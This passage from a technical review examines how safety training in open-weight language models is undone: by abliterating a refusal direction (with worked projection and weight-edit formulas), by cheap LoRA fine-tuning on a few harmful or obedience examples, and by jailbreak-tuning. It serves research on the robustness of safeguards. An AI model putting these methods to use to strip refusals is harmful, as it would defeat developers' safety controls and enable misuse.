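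The main evidence against this explanation comes from the same study. Wei and colleagues froze these weights during fine-tuning, which should have protected refusal if it depended only on them, but cheap fine-tuning still removed the refusals. Changes to other weights could alter the signals that reached the frozen ones or counteract their output. The 3% figure therefore describes one set of weights whose removal is enough to break refusal, but an attacker can also break it without changing them. The figure probably also depends on how a developer trains the model, since Dashtbani and Dmitrienko spread refusal more widely.

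### The pull of pretraining

Developers pretrain models on trillions of tokens but may use only thousands of examples for safety training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that this imbalance makes a model "elastic", meaning that a simple procedure using far less data than the alignment training can return the model's behaviour close to what it was before alignment.

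The theory treats a language model as a text compressor. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits are needed to store it, because a token the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth takes 3. How well a model compresses a dataset therefore measures how well it has learned the data.

Ji and colleagues consider three datasets: a large one, D₁, for pretraining; a much smaller one, D₂, for alignment; and an even smaller one, D₃, for later fine-tuning. They define

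k = size of D₁ / size of D₂

l = size of D₃ / size of D₂

so k is very large and l is very small. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the normalised compression rates for D₁ and D₂. The central result of the theorem is

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl)

The derivatives give the effect of adding a little more fine-tuning data, and Θ means that the two sides are the same size up to a constant factor. The new data therefore affects the model's fit to the alignment data about k times as strongly as its fit to the pretraining data. If the pretraining set were a million times larger than the alignment set, the effect on the fit to the alignment data would be about a million times greater.

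Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, both springs carry the same force, and by Hooke's law

force = stiffness₁ × stretch₁ = stiffness₂ × stretch₂

The stiffer spring stretches less. In the analogy, stiffness is the size of a dataset, and stretch is the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset. The alignment dataset is the smaller one, so it acts as the weaker spring and its divergence changes more.

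The theorem is far from describing real fine-tuning. It assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, but in practice the model trains on them in sequence, and the pretraining text is no longer present when a user fine-tunes the finished model. The most recent data then has an advantage that depends on how long and how fast training runs, neither of which the theorem includes. Something like elasticity could still occur, because the weights carry the effects of pretraining, but showing that it does would require a different argument.

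The theorem also does not establish the direction of the effect. Under the paper's formula, a higher normalised rate means better compression, but the next sentence in the paper describes a lower rate as better. The proof uses the formula, and its conclusion is that both rates rise. Taken literally, this means that fine-tuning improves the model's fit to both older datasets.

The paper's assumptions lead to a different result when the calculation keeps every term. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the relative probabilities that the three datasets give to a piece of text. The jointly trained model gives it

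(k x₁ + x₂ + l x₃) / (k + 1 + l)

The fit to each dataset is the average logarithm of this quantity, weighted by that dataset's own probabilities. The paper assumes that x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent and follow the same distribution. Taking the derivative at l = 0 then gives

k × (change in fit to D₁) + (change in fit to D₂) = 0

The mathematics therefore supports the claim that a dataset's sensitivity is inversely related to its size, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning makes the model lose its alignment. Adding a little unrelated text worsens the model's fit to the pretraining data but improves its fit to the alignment data, because the new text dilutes the influence of the pretraining data.

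### Resistance and rebound

The evidence for elasticity is therefore mainly experimental. In one set of experiments, Ji and colleagues tested what they call resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B and Llama-3 8B on three datasets, covering general instructions, truthful answers and safe answers, and saved a copy after each third of the training. They then trained earlier copies to imitate the answers of later ones, and vice versa.

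Training models back to an earlier stage of fine-tuning produced a lower loss than training them forwards in all 27 comparisons, but the size of the difference varied a lot. Between the first and last copies of Llama-2 7B, the losses on general instructions were 0.167 going backwards and 0.235 going forwards. On safe answers they were 0.2845 and 0.2883, a difference of about 1%. The two directions used different target texts, and a model has a lower loss on text that is easier to predict, so this may explain some of the difference. The experiment also didn't test training models all the way back to the pretrained model.

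The other set of experiments tested rebound, the claim that the further training moves a model, the faster it reverts. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more of the desired training started with better scores, but those scores dropped faster once the opposite training began, then levelled off.

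The same pattern appeared when the opposite training used DPO, at least for film reviews. It was stronger in larger models among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more data, from 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens. The review experiment also showed rebound in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Rebound challenges the idea that more safety training better protects a model against later changes. But it doesn't follow from the theorem, which predicts that a larger alignment dataset should be less sensitive to new data. The scores measured how positive or how safe the outputs were, not how far the model was from its pretrained state, and the second round directly trained the models to be less positive or less safe. A pull towards a shared starting point could explain why the scores of models with more of the desired training fell faster,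 but it doesn't explain why those models ended up with worse scores than the others.

### Reversed preferences

Im and Li found that preferences reversed faster in DPO-trained models than in base models, which suggests an explanation that fits this better. DPO had separated the accepted and rejected statements inside the model and clustered each group more tightly. Reversing the preference then only requires switching which group the model favours, while a base model also has to learn to tell the groups apart.

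For each trait or belief, the training data contained 500 statements that expressed it and 500 that did not. DPO-trained models learned the reversed labels faster for two beliefs, one where the two groups of statements were initially hard to tell apart and one where they were easy to tell apart. On the public dataset of helpful and harmless answers, the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred answers was close to the base model's within the first 100 steps of the reversal.

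The speed therefore came from something the alignment training added, and no pull from pretraining is needed to explain it. The same mechanism could explain the rebound results. Ji and colleagues also saw the same pattern when they reversed the order of their review experiment, with negative reviews first and positive ones second, but both explanations predict that result.

The experiment covers only DPO, and the supporting theory describes changes only to a model's last layer, although the experiments trained more than that layer. The experiment also requires training data that directly reverses the original preferences. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions can weaken refusals too, even though it doesn't obviously reverse those preferences.

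### Where the explanations agree and differ

All of these explanations imply that safety training leaves most of a model's earlier behaviour intact, as the reweighting formula for preference training also suggests. They can all be true at once. For example, safety training could change only a few components of the weight matrices, and that change could mainly affect the first words of an answer. Later training could reverse it quickly because the model already separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

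The two explanations imply different ways to make safety training harder to undo. If shallow training is the main problem, teaching a model to recover later in its answers should also make fine-tuning less damaging. If the imbalance of data is the main problem, a few hundred such examples should make almost no difference, because the pretraining set would still be far larger. The drop from 21.4 to 4.4 in the retest by Bach and colleagues supports the shallow-training explanation, though the fine-tuning in that test used ordinary instructions and was not designed to remove refusals.

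The freezing experiment by Wei and colleagues counts against the idea that safety depends on a fixed set of weights, because protecting those weights should then have worked. It is still plausible that refusal is concentrated in a small part of the network but can also fail in other ways.

Fine-tuning on unrelated data helps distinguish elasticity, the pull back toward pretraining, from the effect that Im and Li describe. Elasticity predicts that almost any further training will erode safety, whereas the sharper internal distinction in Im and Li's account speeds up reversal only when the new data uses that distinction. Bach and colleagues found that one pass over ordinary instructions raised their harmfulness measure from 0.0 to 21.4 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 0.0 to 24.7 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. This result fits elasticity. It also fits the explanation based on position, because answers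 to ordinary instructions almost always open by complying. A fairer test would fine-tune models on text that contains no answers to requests.

The explanations also differ on whether the problem should get worse as models grow. The rebound experiments suggest that larger models with more pretraining will lose their safety training faster. Neither the position of the changes nor their location in the weights implies this trend. The evidence for the trend comes mostly from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the tests of pretraining volume used only one small model.

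## Steering and editing the refusal direction

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals without showing how a model produces them. Arditi and colleagues studied the mechanism by comparing a chat model's internal activations on requests it refuses and requests it answers. They found that they could switch most refusals on or off by changing a single direction in the residual stream. This result led to abliteration, but it is primarily a claim about how these models work. Later studies have supported parts of that claim and complicated others.

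### A difference between two averages

At each token, the residual stream is a vector of several thousand numbers. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and recorded this vector just after the end of the request, where the model is about to start its answer. They then took the difference between the two averages:

d = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

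Harmful requests differ in topic, length and wording, and averaging cancels out most of those differences. This leaves whatever the harmful requests tend to share and the harmless ones tend to lack. Dividing d by its length gives a unit vector r, which has the same direction as d and a length of 1.

As an invented example, suppose activations have two numbers instead of thousands, and their average is (4, 5) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is d = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = d/5 = (0.6, 0.8).

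Adding d to an activation moves it by the difference between the two averages, so an activation at the harmless average of (1, 1) moves to the harmful average of (4, 5). If refusal depends on this direction, the model should then refuse harmless requests, as Gemma did with the question about yoga. Arditi and colleagues repeated the test with 100 harmless instructions on each of their 13 models. The models rarely refused them normally, but began to refuse them once the researchers added d.

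### Removing the direction

The opposite test removes the direction from an activation x and keeps everything else:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. Because r has length 1, this gives the distance that x extends along r. For x = (3, 1):

r·x = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6

r(r·x) = (1.56, 2.08)

x′ = (3, 1) − (1.56, 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08)

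The result has no component along r, since 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0, and the part of x perpendicular to r is unchanged. The projection removes one of the two dimensions in this example, but in a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, it leaves the other 4,095 unchanged.

Applying the same formula to the example's average harmful request, (4, 5), and average harmless request, (1, 1), gives (0.16, −0.12) both times. The averages differ only along r, so removing that direction always makes them identical at that point in the network. Individual requests still differ in other ways, and later layers could use those differences to produce a refusal.

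Adding d moves every activation 5 units along r, while removal takes away each activation's entire component along r, so the two operations are not exact opposites. That component is 6.4 units for the harmful average and 1.4 for the harmless average, so removal changes harmless activations too. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, notes that removing the direction also removes part of the harmless average, and that some later methods correct for this.

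### From steering to a permanent edit

Arditi and colleagues first removed the direction by steering, projecting it out at every layer and every token while the model ran. The same operation can move into the weights because of how the residual stream is built up. A layer contributes to it by multiplying an internal vector t by a matrix W and adding the result, Wt. Steering lets the layer do this and then subtracts the part along r. The permanent version changes the matrix in advance:

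W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

For any t, the new matrix gives

W′t = Wt − r(r·Wt)

which is the same projection, now applied to the layer's contribution. A contribution of (3, 1) would come out as (1.44, −1.08).

The residual stream is the sum of all these contributions and the token's initial vector. If none of the terms has a component along r, neither does the sum. So editing every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the one that supplies the initial vectors, has exactly the same effect as steering at every step. The change to each matrix has rank one, far smaller than the set of safety-critical components that Wei, Huang and colleagues found.

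The proof assumes that each matrix's output goes straight into the residual stream. Some architectures normalise the output first, and Young points out that this can reintroduce part of the removed direction. The proof also covers only removing a direction, not adding a vector.

Steering produces the same outputs as the edit, but only steering is reversible. The edited file doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the original matrices, though this matters little while the original model can still be downloaded. Further training could also make the edited matrices write along r again. Someone who steers a model can vary the strength or steer only some requests.

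### How much of refusal the direction controls

The 13 models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The Qwen and Yi models had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning, and the Gemma and Llama models through preference training. Finding a refusal direction in both groups is useful evidence because the theoretical case for reversible refusals is much weaker for supervised fine-tuning than for preference training.

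Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction reduced refusals and produced answers that a separate model classified as unsafe. Arditi and colleagues also tested some of the edited models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests with its own classifier. The table gives the percentage of these requests that each model complied with, according to the classifier.

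| Model | Original, with its system prompt | Edited, with its system prompt | Edited, without a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Llama-2's default system prompt contains lengthy instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's contains only an instruction to be a helpful assistant. Arditi and colleagues found that giving Llama-2's prompt to the edited Qwen models had little effect, which suggests that the prompt's wording alone does not explain the difference between the two families. Success fell from 79.2% to 75.5% for the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% for the 14B model. They then tried 12 different system prompts on both families' 7B models. The edited Llama-2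 averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and the edited Qwen averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

The model families therefore differ in how strongly they respond to a system prompt, and the wording explains only part of the difference. The edited Llama-2 can still withhold a harmful answer when instructed to, so the removed direction cannot be the only way the model does this. The classifier's percentages don't show whether Llama-2 refused in these cases or gave a harmless answer instead. Private users can omit the system prompt, so the last column better shows what the edit achieves for them.

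Another experiment suggests that the direction also plays a part in refusals when no one is intervening on it. Attackers can sometimes stop a refusal by appending a string of apparently meaningless text to a request. Arditi and colleagues studied one such string on Qwen 1.8B with 128 harmful requests. The activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction when the requests appeared alone or with random text appended. With the attack string, they looked much like activations on harmless requests. The attention components that normally wrote most strongly to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the string. The experiment tested only one string on one small model, so the result may not hold for such attacks in general.

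The refusal direction may exist before safety training, which would then strengthen a behaviour the model already had. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites Kissane and colleagues, who found that base models already refuse a substantial number of requests and that refusal directions taken from chat models also work in them.

### Refusal and harmfulness

Arditi and colleagues named the direction after its effect but acknowledge that it might represent something else, such as harm or danger. Their method can't distinguish these possibilities because most of the requests that models refuse are harmful, so the difference between the two averages could reflect either refusal or harm.

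Models sometimes answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such cases to distinguish harmfulness from refusal in the activations of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the request with activations a few tokens later, at the end of the formatting markers that separate the request from the answer. At the end of the request, activations grouped mainly by harmfulness, so those for harmful requests the model answered still resembled those for harmful requests it refused. At the end of the markers, activations grouped mainly by whether the model was about to refuse.

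Zhao and colleagues then computed one direction at each position and designed a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if not. For a harmless request, the correct answer was "No", which also expresses refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction pushed the answer towards "Certainly", as if the model now classed the request as harmful, while adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No".

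When the model was asked whether a harmless request was harmful, subtracting the refusal direction tended to change its answer from "No" to "Certainly". If the direction represented harm, subtracting it should not have made the model call harmless requests harmful. The direction seems instead to push the model towards or away from words of refusal, whatever the question. On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

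The harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular in Llama-2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, but they are still connected. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made Llama-3 refuse up to 94% of them, compared with up to 100% for the refusal direction. The effect was much weaker in the other two models. One possible explanation is that the model first represents a request as harmful, that this normally contributes to refusal, and that the strength of the link varies between models.

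Removing the refusal direction then breaks the link between detecting harm and refusing, without making the model treat harmful requests as harmless. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests and found that the models began to comply with new ones, but their internal signal of harmfulness barely changed. Im and Li's explanation of fast reversal also relies on the model still distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. A decensored model may therefore still detect harmful requests fairly well, even though this no longer affects its answers.

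### One direction or many

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tested whether all kinds of refusal share one direction by computing a direction for each of 11 sets of refusals in Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Refusals over safety and content policy formed one group, and refusals of vague or impossible requests formed another.

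Adding any of these directions still had nearly the same effect. As the strength rose, the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. At the strengths used for the main results, most of the steered models refused almost everything, so differences between the directions would be hard to see, but the study reports the same pattern at weaker settings. The choice of direction did affect the wording of the refusals. A direction taken from requests that treat the model as a person produced answers about not being human, and one taken from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

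The directions were less interchangeable when the researchers removed them. Removing the direction for general safety refusals reversed only 12.5% of refusals across the full test set in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama-3 and 1.8% in Gemma. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets reversed 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. The low figures are puzzling because the same paper reports that removing the safety direction made safety-style refusals collapse. Six of the 11 sets consisted of refusals on safety, policy or professional grounds. The low figures also fit poorly with the earlier results on 13 models. The success of the mixed direction is the firmer finding until someone repeats this part of the study.

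The mixed direction is a single direction, so the study partly supports the claim its title disputes. Averaging can explain some of the mixed direction's success. If 11 unit vectors all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another, their average has a similarity of about 0.74 with each of them, so it matches each kind of refusal more closely than the direction for any other kind does. The researchers also analyzed the directions with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that describe an activation as a combination of a few active features. The 11 directions shared a small set of features, but many other features appeared in only one or two kinds of refusal. None of the sets covered political censorship, so the shared features may not extend to it.

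Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for multiple directions within safety refusals alone. They trained each direction instead of computing it by averaging activations. Adding the direction had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful ones while its answers to harmless ones changed little. They then extended the search to regions in which every direction meets these conditions.

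They call such a region a concept cone. It consists of every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with each λ at least zero and not all of them zero

where b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular unit vectors and n is the dimension of the cone. With n = 1, the cone is a single direction. With n = 2, it is the quarter-plane between b₁ and b₂, and a blend such as (0.6, 0.8) should control refusal as well as either edge does. The weights can't be negative, because a negative amount of one vector could cancel the effect of another.

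Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As the dimension rose, more of the directions sampled from a cone failed to stop refusals. This began at lower dimensions in the smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of adding dimensions levelled off at four.

Even if b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular, removing either one can stop a refusal, because doing so may also weaken the other in later layers. The projection itself leaves the other direction unchanged, but later layers calculate their outputs from the altered activations, and those outputs may contain less of it. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this reduction with the mean-difference direction and a second direction they had trained to be perpendicular to it.

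They therefore set a stricter test, under which two directions count as independent only if removing either one doesn't change how strongly the other is present in the activations at any layer. Several directions came close to meeting this condition and still controlled refusal, but less effectively. Removing the first such direction in Gemma 2 2B produced harmful answers to about 36% of requests, and removing later ones tended to produce fewer. Removing several together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the mean-difference direction.

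These experiments rule out the strictest version of the original claim, that refusal depends on one direction alone. They are weaker evidence of how many mechanisms the models use in normal operation, because training can find directions that matter only when someone intervenes on them. Wollschläger and colleagues partly address this by showing that text added to a request can suppress one of the independent directions, so input alone can affect it. But they trained every direction towards the same target answers, which they had produced using the mean-difference direction, and they acknowledge that this may have limited how much the directions could differ.

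The main disagreement about decensoring is whether it requires removing more than one direction. Young reviews evidence on both sides, including a study in which removing several directions worked better than removing one and another in which a single dimension was enough to steer safety refusals. Young also points out that even if refusal occupies many dimensions, it may not be necessary to remove them all. A network with several routes to refusal can stop refusing when one of them fails, if the others depend on it or are too weak to trigger a refusal alone. That would explain how Arditi and colleagues got such large effects from one direction in models where other researchers later found more. Some newer methods remove several directions, and others don't rely on directions at all.

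### Models that reason before they answer

An ordinary chat model starts its answer as soon as the request ends, so the processing that leads to a refusal has usually happened by then. Reasoning models first write a long chain of thought, and a refusal could develop at any point in it. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) studied four such open-weight models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* Three were trained to imitate a larger model's output: the versions of DeepSeek-R1 built on Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, and Qwen3-8B. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was trained with reinforcement learning to reason about safety rules.

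For each of 1,946 requests, the researchers generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain. They scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full, specific compliance. Many requests came close to a pattern in which every answer from one chain scores 0 and every answer from another scores 1, which would mean that the chain, and not the request alone, determines whether the model refuses or complies. Scores varied much less among answers that shared a chain than among answers that shared only a request, and in GPT-OSS they hardly varied once the chain was fixed.

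In the Llama-based R1 model, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome for requests where the outcome varied. Two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 attempts each. The same openings had broadly similar effects on the other R1 model, which was distilled from the same teacher. This looks like shallow alignment, but at the start of the reasoning instead of the start of the answer. The outcome emerged more gradually in GPT-OSS, possibly because of its safety training, though its larger size and different design could also explain the difference.

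Yamaguchi and colleagues then removed a refusal direction from each model. The table shows the results for directions computed from the chains of thought. A score below 0.4 counted as a refusal. The last column covers 24 requests that all four models had originally refused.

| Model | Refusals before removal, 487 requests | Refusals after removal, 487 requests | Average score after removal, 24 requests |
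|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (Llama 8B) | 38.7% | 0.4% | 0.89 |
| R1 (Qwen 7B) | 29.8% | 3.9% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 7.5% | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 3.5% | 0.52 |

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that removal works less reliably in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. The last column supports this, but in the larger test refusals became rare in all four models. The comparison also relies on results from the earlier study, which used different requests and judges. Testing reasoning and ordinary models under the same conditions would be more convincing.

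The results also depended on which activations the direction was computed from. With a direction computed at the end of the request, the Llama-based R1 model scored 0.29 on the 24 requests instead of 0.89. The two directions had low cosine similarity in most cases, which suggests that more than one direction contributes to refusal in these models too.

The damage to other abilities is the stronger evidence for a difference. Scores on tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning typically fell by a relative 5% to 30%, with two exceptions. By contrast, Arditi and colleagues had found little change on most such tests in ordinary chat models. When the researchers removed the end-of-request direction from GPT-OSS, about 40% of its chains of thought on the 24 requests never finished, and some of the failures were endless loops or gibberish. The answers it completed scored very highly for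 compliance, so its average of 0.56 reflects broken reasoning more than remaining refusal.

Yamaguchi and colleagues take these losses as a sign that the direction partly overlaps with the activations the models use for reasoning. The length of the chains could also contribute, because a reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens with altered activations before it answers. A disturbance too small to matter in a short reply therefore has many more chances to cause a reasoning error.

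## Fine-tuning on new data

Removing a refusal direction requires finding it first. Fine-tuning doesn't require any knowledge of how the model refuses. As in a developer's own supervised fine-tuning, someone trains the finished model on requests paired with the answers they want, by lowering

−log P(answer | request)

summed over all the examples. Nothing in this objective refers to refusal. Training adjusts whichever weights make the example answers more likely, and those weights also affect the model's answers to everything else. People who fine-tune a model to remove its refusals rely on this spillover. It can also weaken refusals in a model whose owner wanted to keep them.

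### A small add-on matrix

Training a model takes much more memory than running it, because the usual training software stores extra numbers for every weight it updates. For the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, put the requirement at 1.2 terabytes. Their method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W₀, the model uses

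W = W₀ + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, which makes 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4% of the original. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

For GPT-3, this cut the memory needed to 350 gigabytes. Training ran only about 25% faster because the computer still had to run the whole frozen model at every step. Results on three language tasks were about as good as with full fine-tuning, or better. After training, the model's owner can add BA to W₀ to get an ordinary model of the same size and speed, or keep A and B as a separate file. For GPT-3, that file took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model. Researchers still build on the method, and *BaLoRA* (2026) presents a variant based on Bayesian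 statistics.

### What the early studies cost

Llama 2-Chat 70B was among the most capable open-weight models of 2023, and Meta had worked extensively on its safety training. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, undid most of that training with one GPU and less than $200, including the cost of generating the training examples. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests in seven categories, while the modified model refused 5. The modified model also scored one percentage point higher on each of two general benchmarks, which is too small a gain to show improvement but indicates that the fine-tuning did no obvious damage.

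A year later, the computing cost was almost nothing. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) used standard methods to remove the safety training from Llama 3 8B in five minutes for under $0.50, and from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for under $2.50. Newer methods cut the times to one minute and 30 minutes, respectively. The phrase "cents in costs" in the paper's conclusion fits the smaller model but not the larger one.

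Part of the fall from $200 to $2.50 comes from counting different things. Volkov counted only rented computing time and reused training examples from earlier projects, while the $200 also covered making the examples. Anyone who can get suitable examples pays only the lower amount, and people who only want the result don't have to train anything. Volkov points out that the finished add-on is under 100 megabytes and works on any copy of the same model.

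These studies measured refusal much more carefully than they measured the quality of the new answers. Volkov acknowledges that a model could score well by attempting every request and writing gibberish, and offers only an informal judgment that the harmful answers looked reasonable. The general benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice exams, which would probably reveal a badly broken model but not whether its answers to formerly refused requests were correct.

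### Ten examples, or none that are harmful

Very little data was enough. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on several kinds of examples. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests that covered 11 categories and did not overlap with the training examples. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the percentage that received a 5.

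| Training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful | 1.8 to 88.8 | 0.3 to 50.0 |
| 100 harmful | 1.8 to 91.8 | 0.3 to 80.0 |
| 10 encouraging obedience, none harmful | 0 to 87.3 | 0 to 72.1 |
| Ordinary instructions, first collection | 5.5 to 31.8 | 0.3 to 16.1 |
| Ordinary instructions, second collection | 4.5 to 23.9 | 0.6 to 12.1 |

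The starting values vary because each comparison used a different system prompt. The obedience figures are the highest from several lengths of training, and that test kept the obedience instructions in the prompt. The original models refused under the same instructions, so the training caused the change, but the figures don't show how the fine-tuned models would respond to a request without those instructions.

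The often-repeated claim that removing safety training costs less than $0.20 comes from fine-tuning GPT-3.5, a closed model, on ten examples. OpenAI ran that training on its own servers for that price. The relevant result for open weights is the one for Llama-2. After just five updates to its weights, using ten harmful examples, its responses to half of the test requests got the highest harmfulness rating.

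Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can weaken a model's refusals unintentionally. Qi and colleagues point out that a company training a model to tutor schoolchildren could remove some of the model's safety training without noticing. Mixing in examples of refusals helped, but did not fully restore the original behaviour. Adding 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples reduced GPT-3.5's rate of harmful responses from 91.8% to 23.0%. Someone who wants to remove the refusals will leave such examples out.

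Qi and colleagues suggest that new training may make a model forget its safety training, or that training a model to be helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless. Another possible explanation is elasticity, the proposed pull back towards pretraining. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two collections of ordinary instructions and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. Harmful compliance rose substantially in every case. They then had the Llama model answer the same instructions and trained it on its own answers, which damaged its safety far less. So the content or format of the new answers appears to matter more than the act of training.

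The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but it links to the pretrained versions, which have had no chat training. If the researchers used those versions, part of the increase may come from the models learning to answer questions at all. That would also explain why a model learned so little from its own answers. The experiment needs repeating on models that clearly refused to begin with.

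The study's other finding, that results vary with the random seed, holds either way. The seed controls chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run five times, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests that a model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Most studies of fine-tuning report a single run, so a difference of a few points between two methods, or between a defended model and an undefended one, may be due to chance. The jump from 0.3% to 50% is far too large to be due to chance.

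GPT-4o-mini became slightly safer after the same kind of training. Fraser and colleagues attribute this to safeguards that OpenAI applies during or after fine-tuning on its servers. Someone who trains a downloaded model faces no such safeguards.

### Later models

More capable models were no harder to change. In *Illusory Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in February 2025, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a version of DeepSeek-R1. They combined fine-tuning with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past refusals, so that the models learned to comply whenever the jailbreak appeared. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost all harmful requests, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80% on a measure that takes into account how specific and convincing an answer is.

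Only the DeepSeek model has open weights, and it was the 70-billion-parameter version distilled from R1, not R1 itself. Murphy and colleagues tried more than 30 variants of the attack on it and found no subject that it consistently refused. Seven of the variants got it to answer even the request it refused most often.

One of those variants scored better than the version Murphy and colleagues reported, with a harmfulness score above 93% and a refusal rate of 1.7%. When they read its answers, they found that the model had stopped reasoning and that its answers were much worse. They had checked by hand that the reported version usually gave detailed answers. Anyone relying on the automatic score alone would have picked the damaged model as the best result.

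### Unlocking and teaching

Fine-tuning can get a model to give answers it would otherwise refuse, either by unlocking an ability it already has or by teaching it something new. Most of the evidence so far concerns unlocking. Ten examples cannot contain the answers to 330 other requests. The obedience examples contained no harmful information, so the models either already knew what they then wrote or made it up.

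In the study of Llama 2-Chat 70B, the effect of fine-tuning also spread, though not completely, to a subject missing from the training data. Lermen and colleagues tested the modified model on 103 requests involving copyright, which the training data did not cover. The paper's overall refusal rate of 1.9% implies that the model refused about 12 of these, or 12%, compared with 0.6% of requests on the subjects that the training covered.

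The reweighting account of preference training would predict this, since it treats the compliant answers as present but improbable. Hu and colleagues found something comparable inside GPT-3, though they were training it for ordinary tasks. In the layer they examined, the add-on mostly took directions that the original matrix contained but used only weakly, and strengthened them by a factor of about 21. They suggest that low-rank training brings out features the model learned in pretraining but did not emphasise.

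But fine-tuning can make a model willing to answer far more questions than it can answer correctly. In the ten-example study, GPT-4 rated how badly each answer violated the rules, and a dangerous-sounding procedure that doesn't work can violate them as badly as one that does. If a few examples make a model answer correctly on a subject they never mention, it already had the ability, but if we don't know whether its answers are correct, we can conclude only that it no longer refuses. Even correct answers are weaker evidence of existing ability when the training set is larger, because thousands of harmful answers may contain some of the knowledge being tested.

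Fine-tuning can also teach a model new skills. Hu and colleagues expect a small add-on to fall short when the task is far from anything in pretraining, such as a new language. Teaching dangerous skills would presumably require more data, more computing and people who can tell good answers from bad ones. Measuring how much this training adds requires comparing three versions of a model: the released one, one that no longer refuses, and one with further training in the dangerous subject.

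### OpenAI's test before a release

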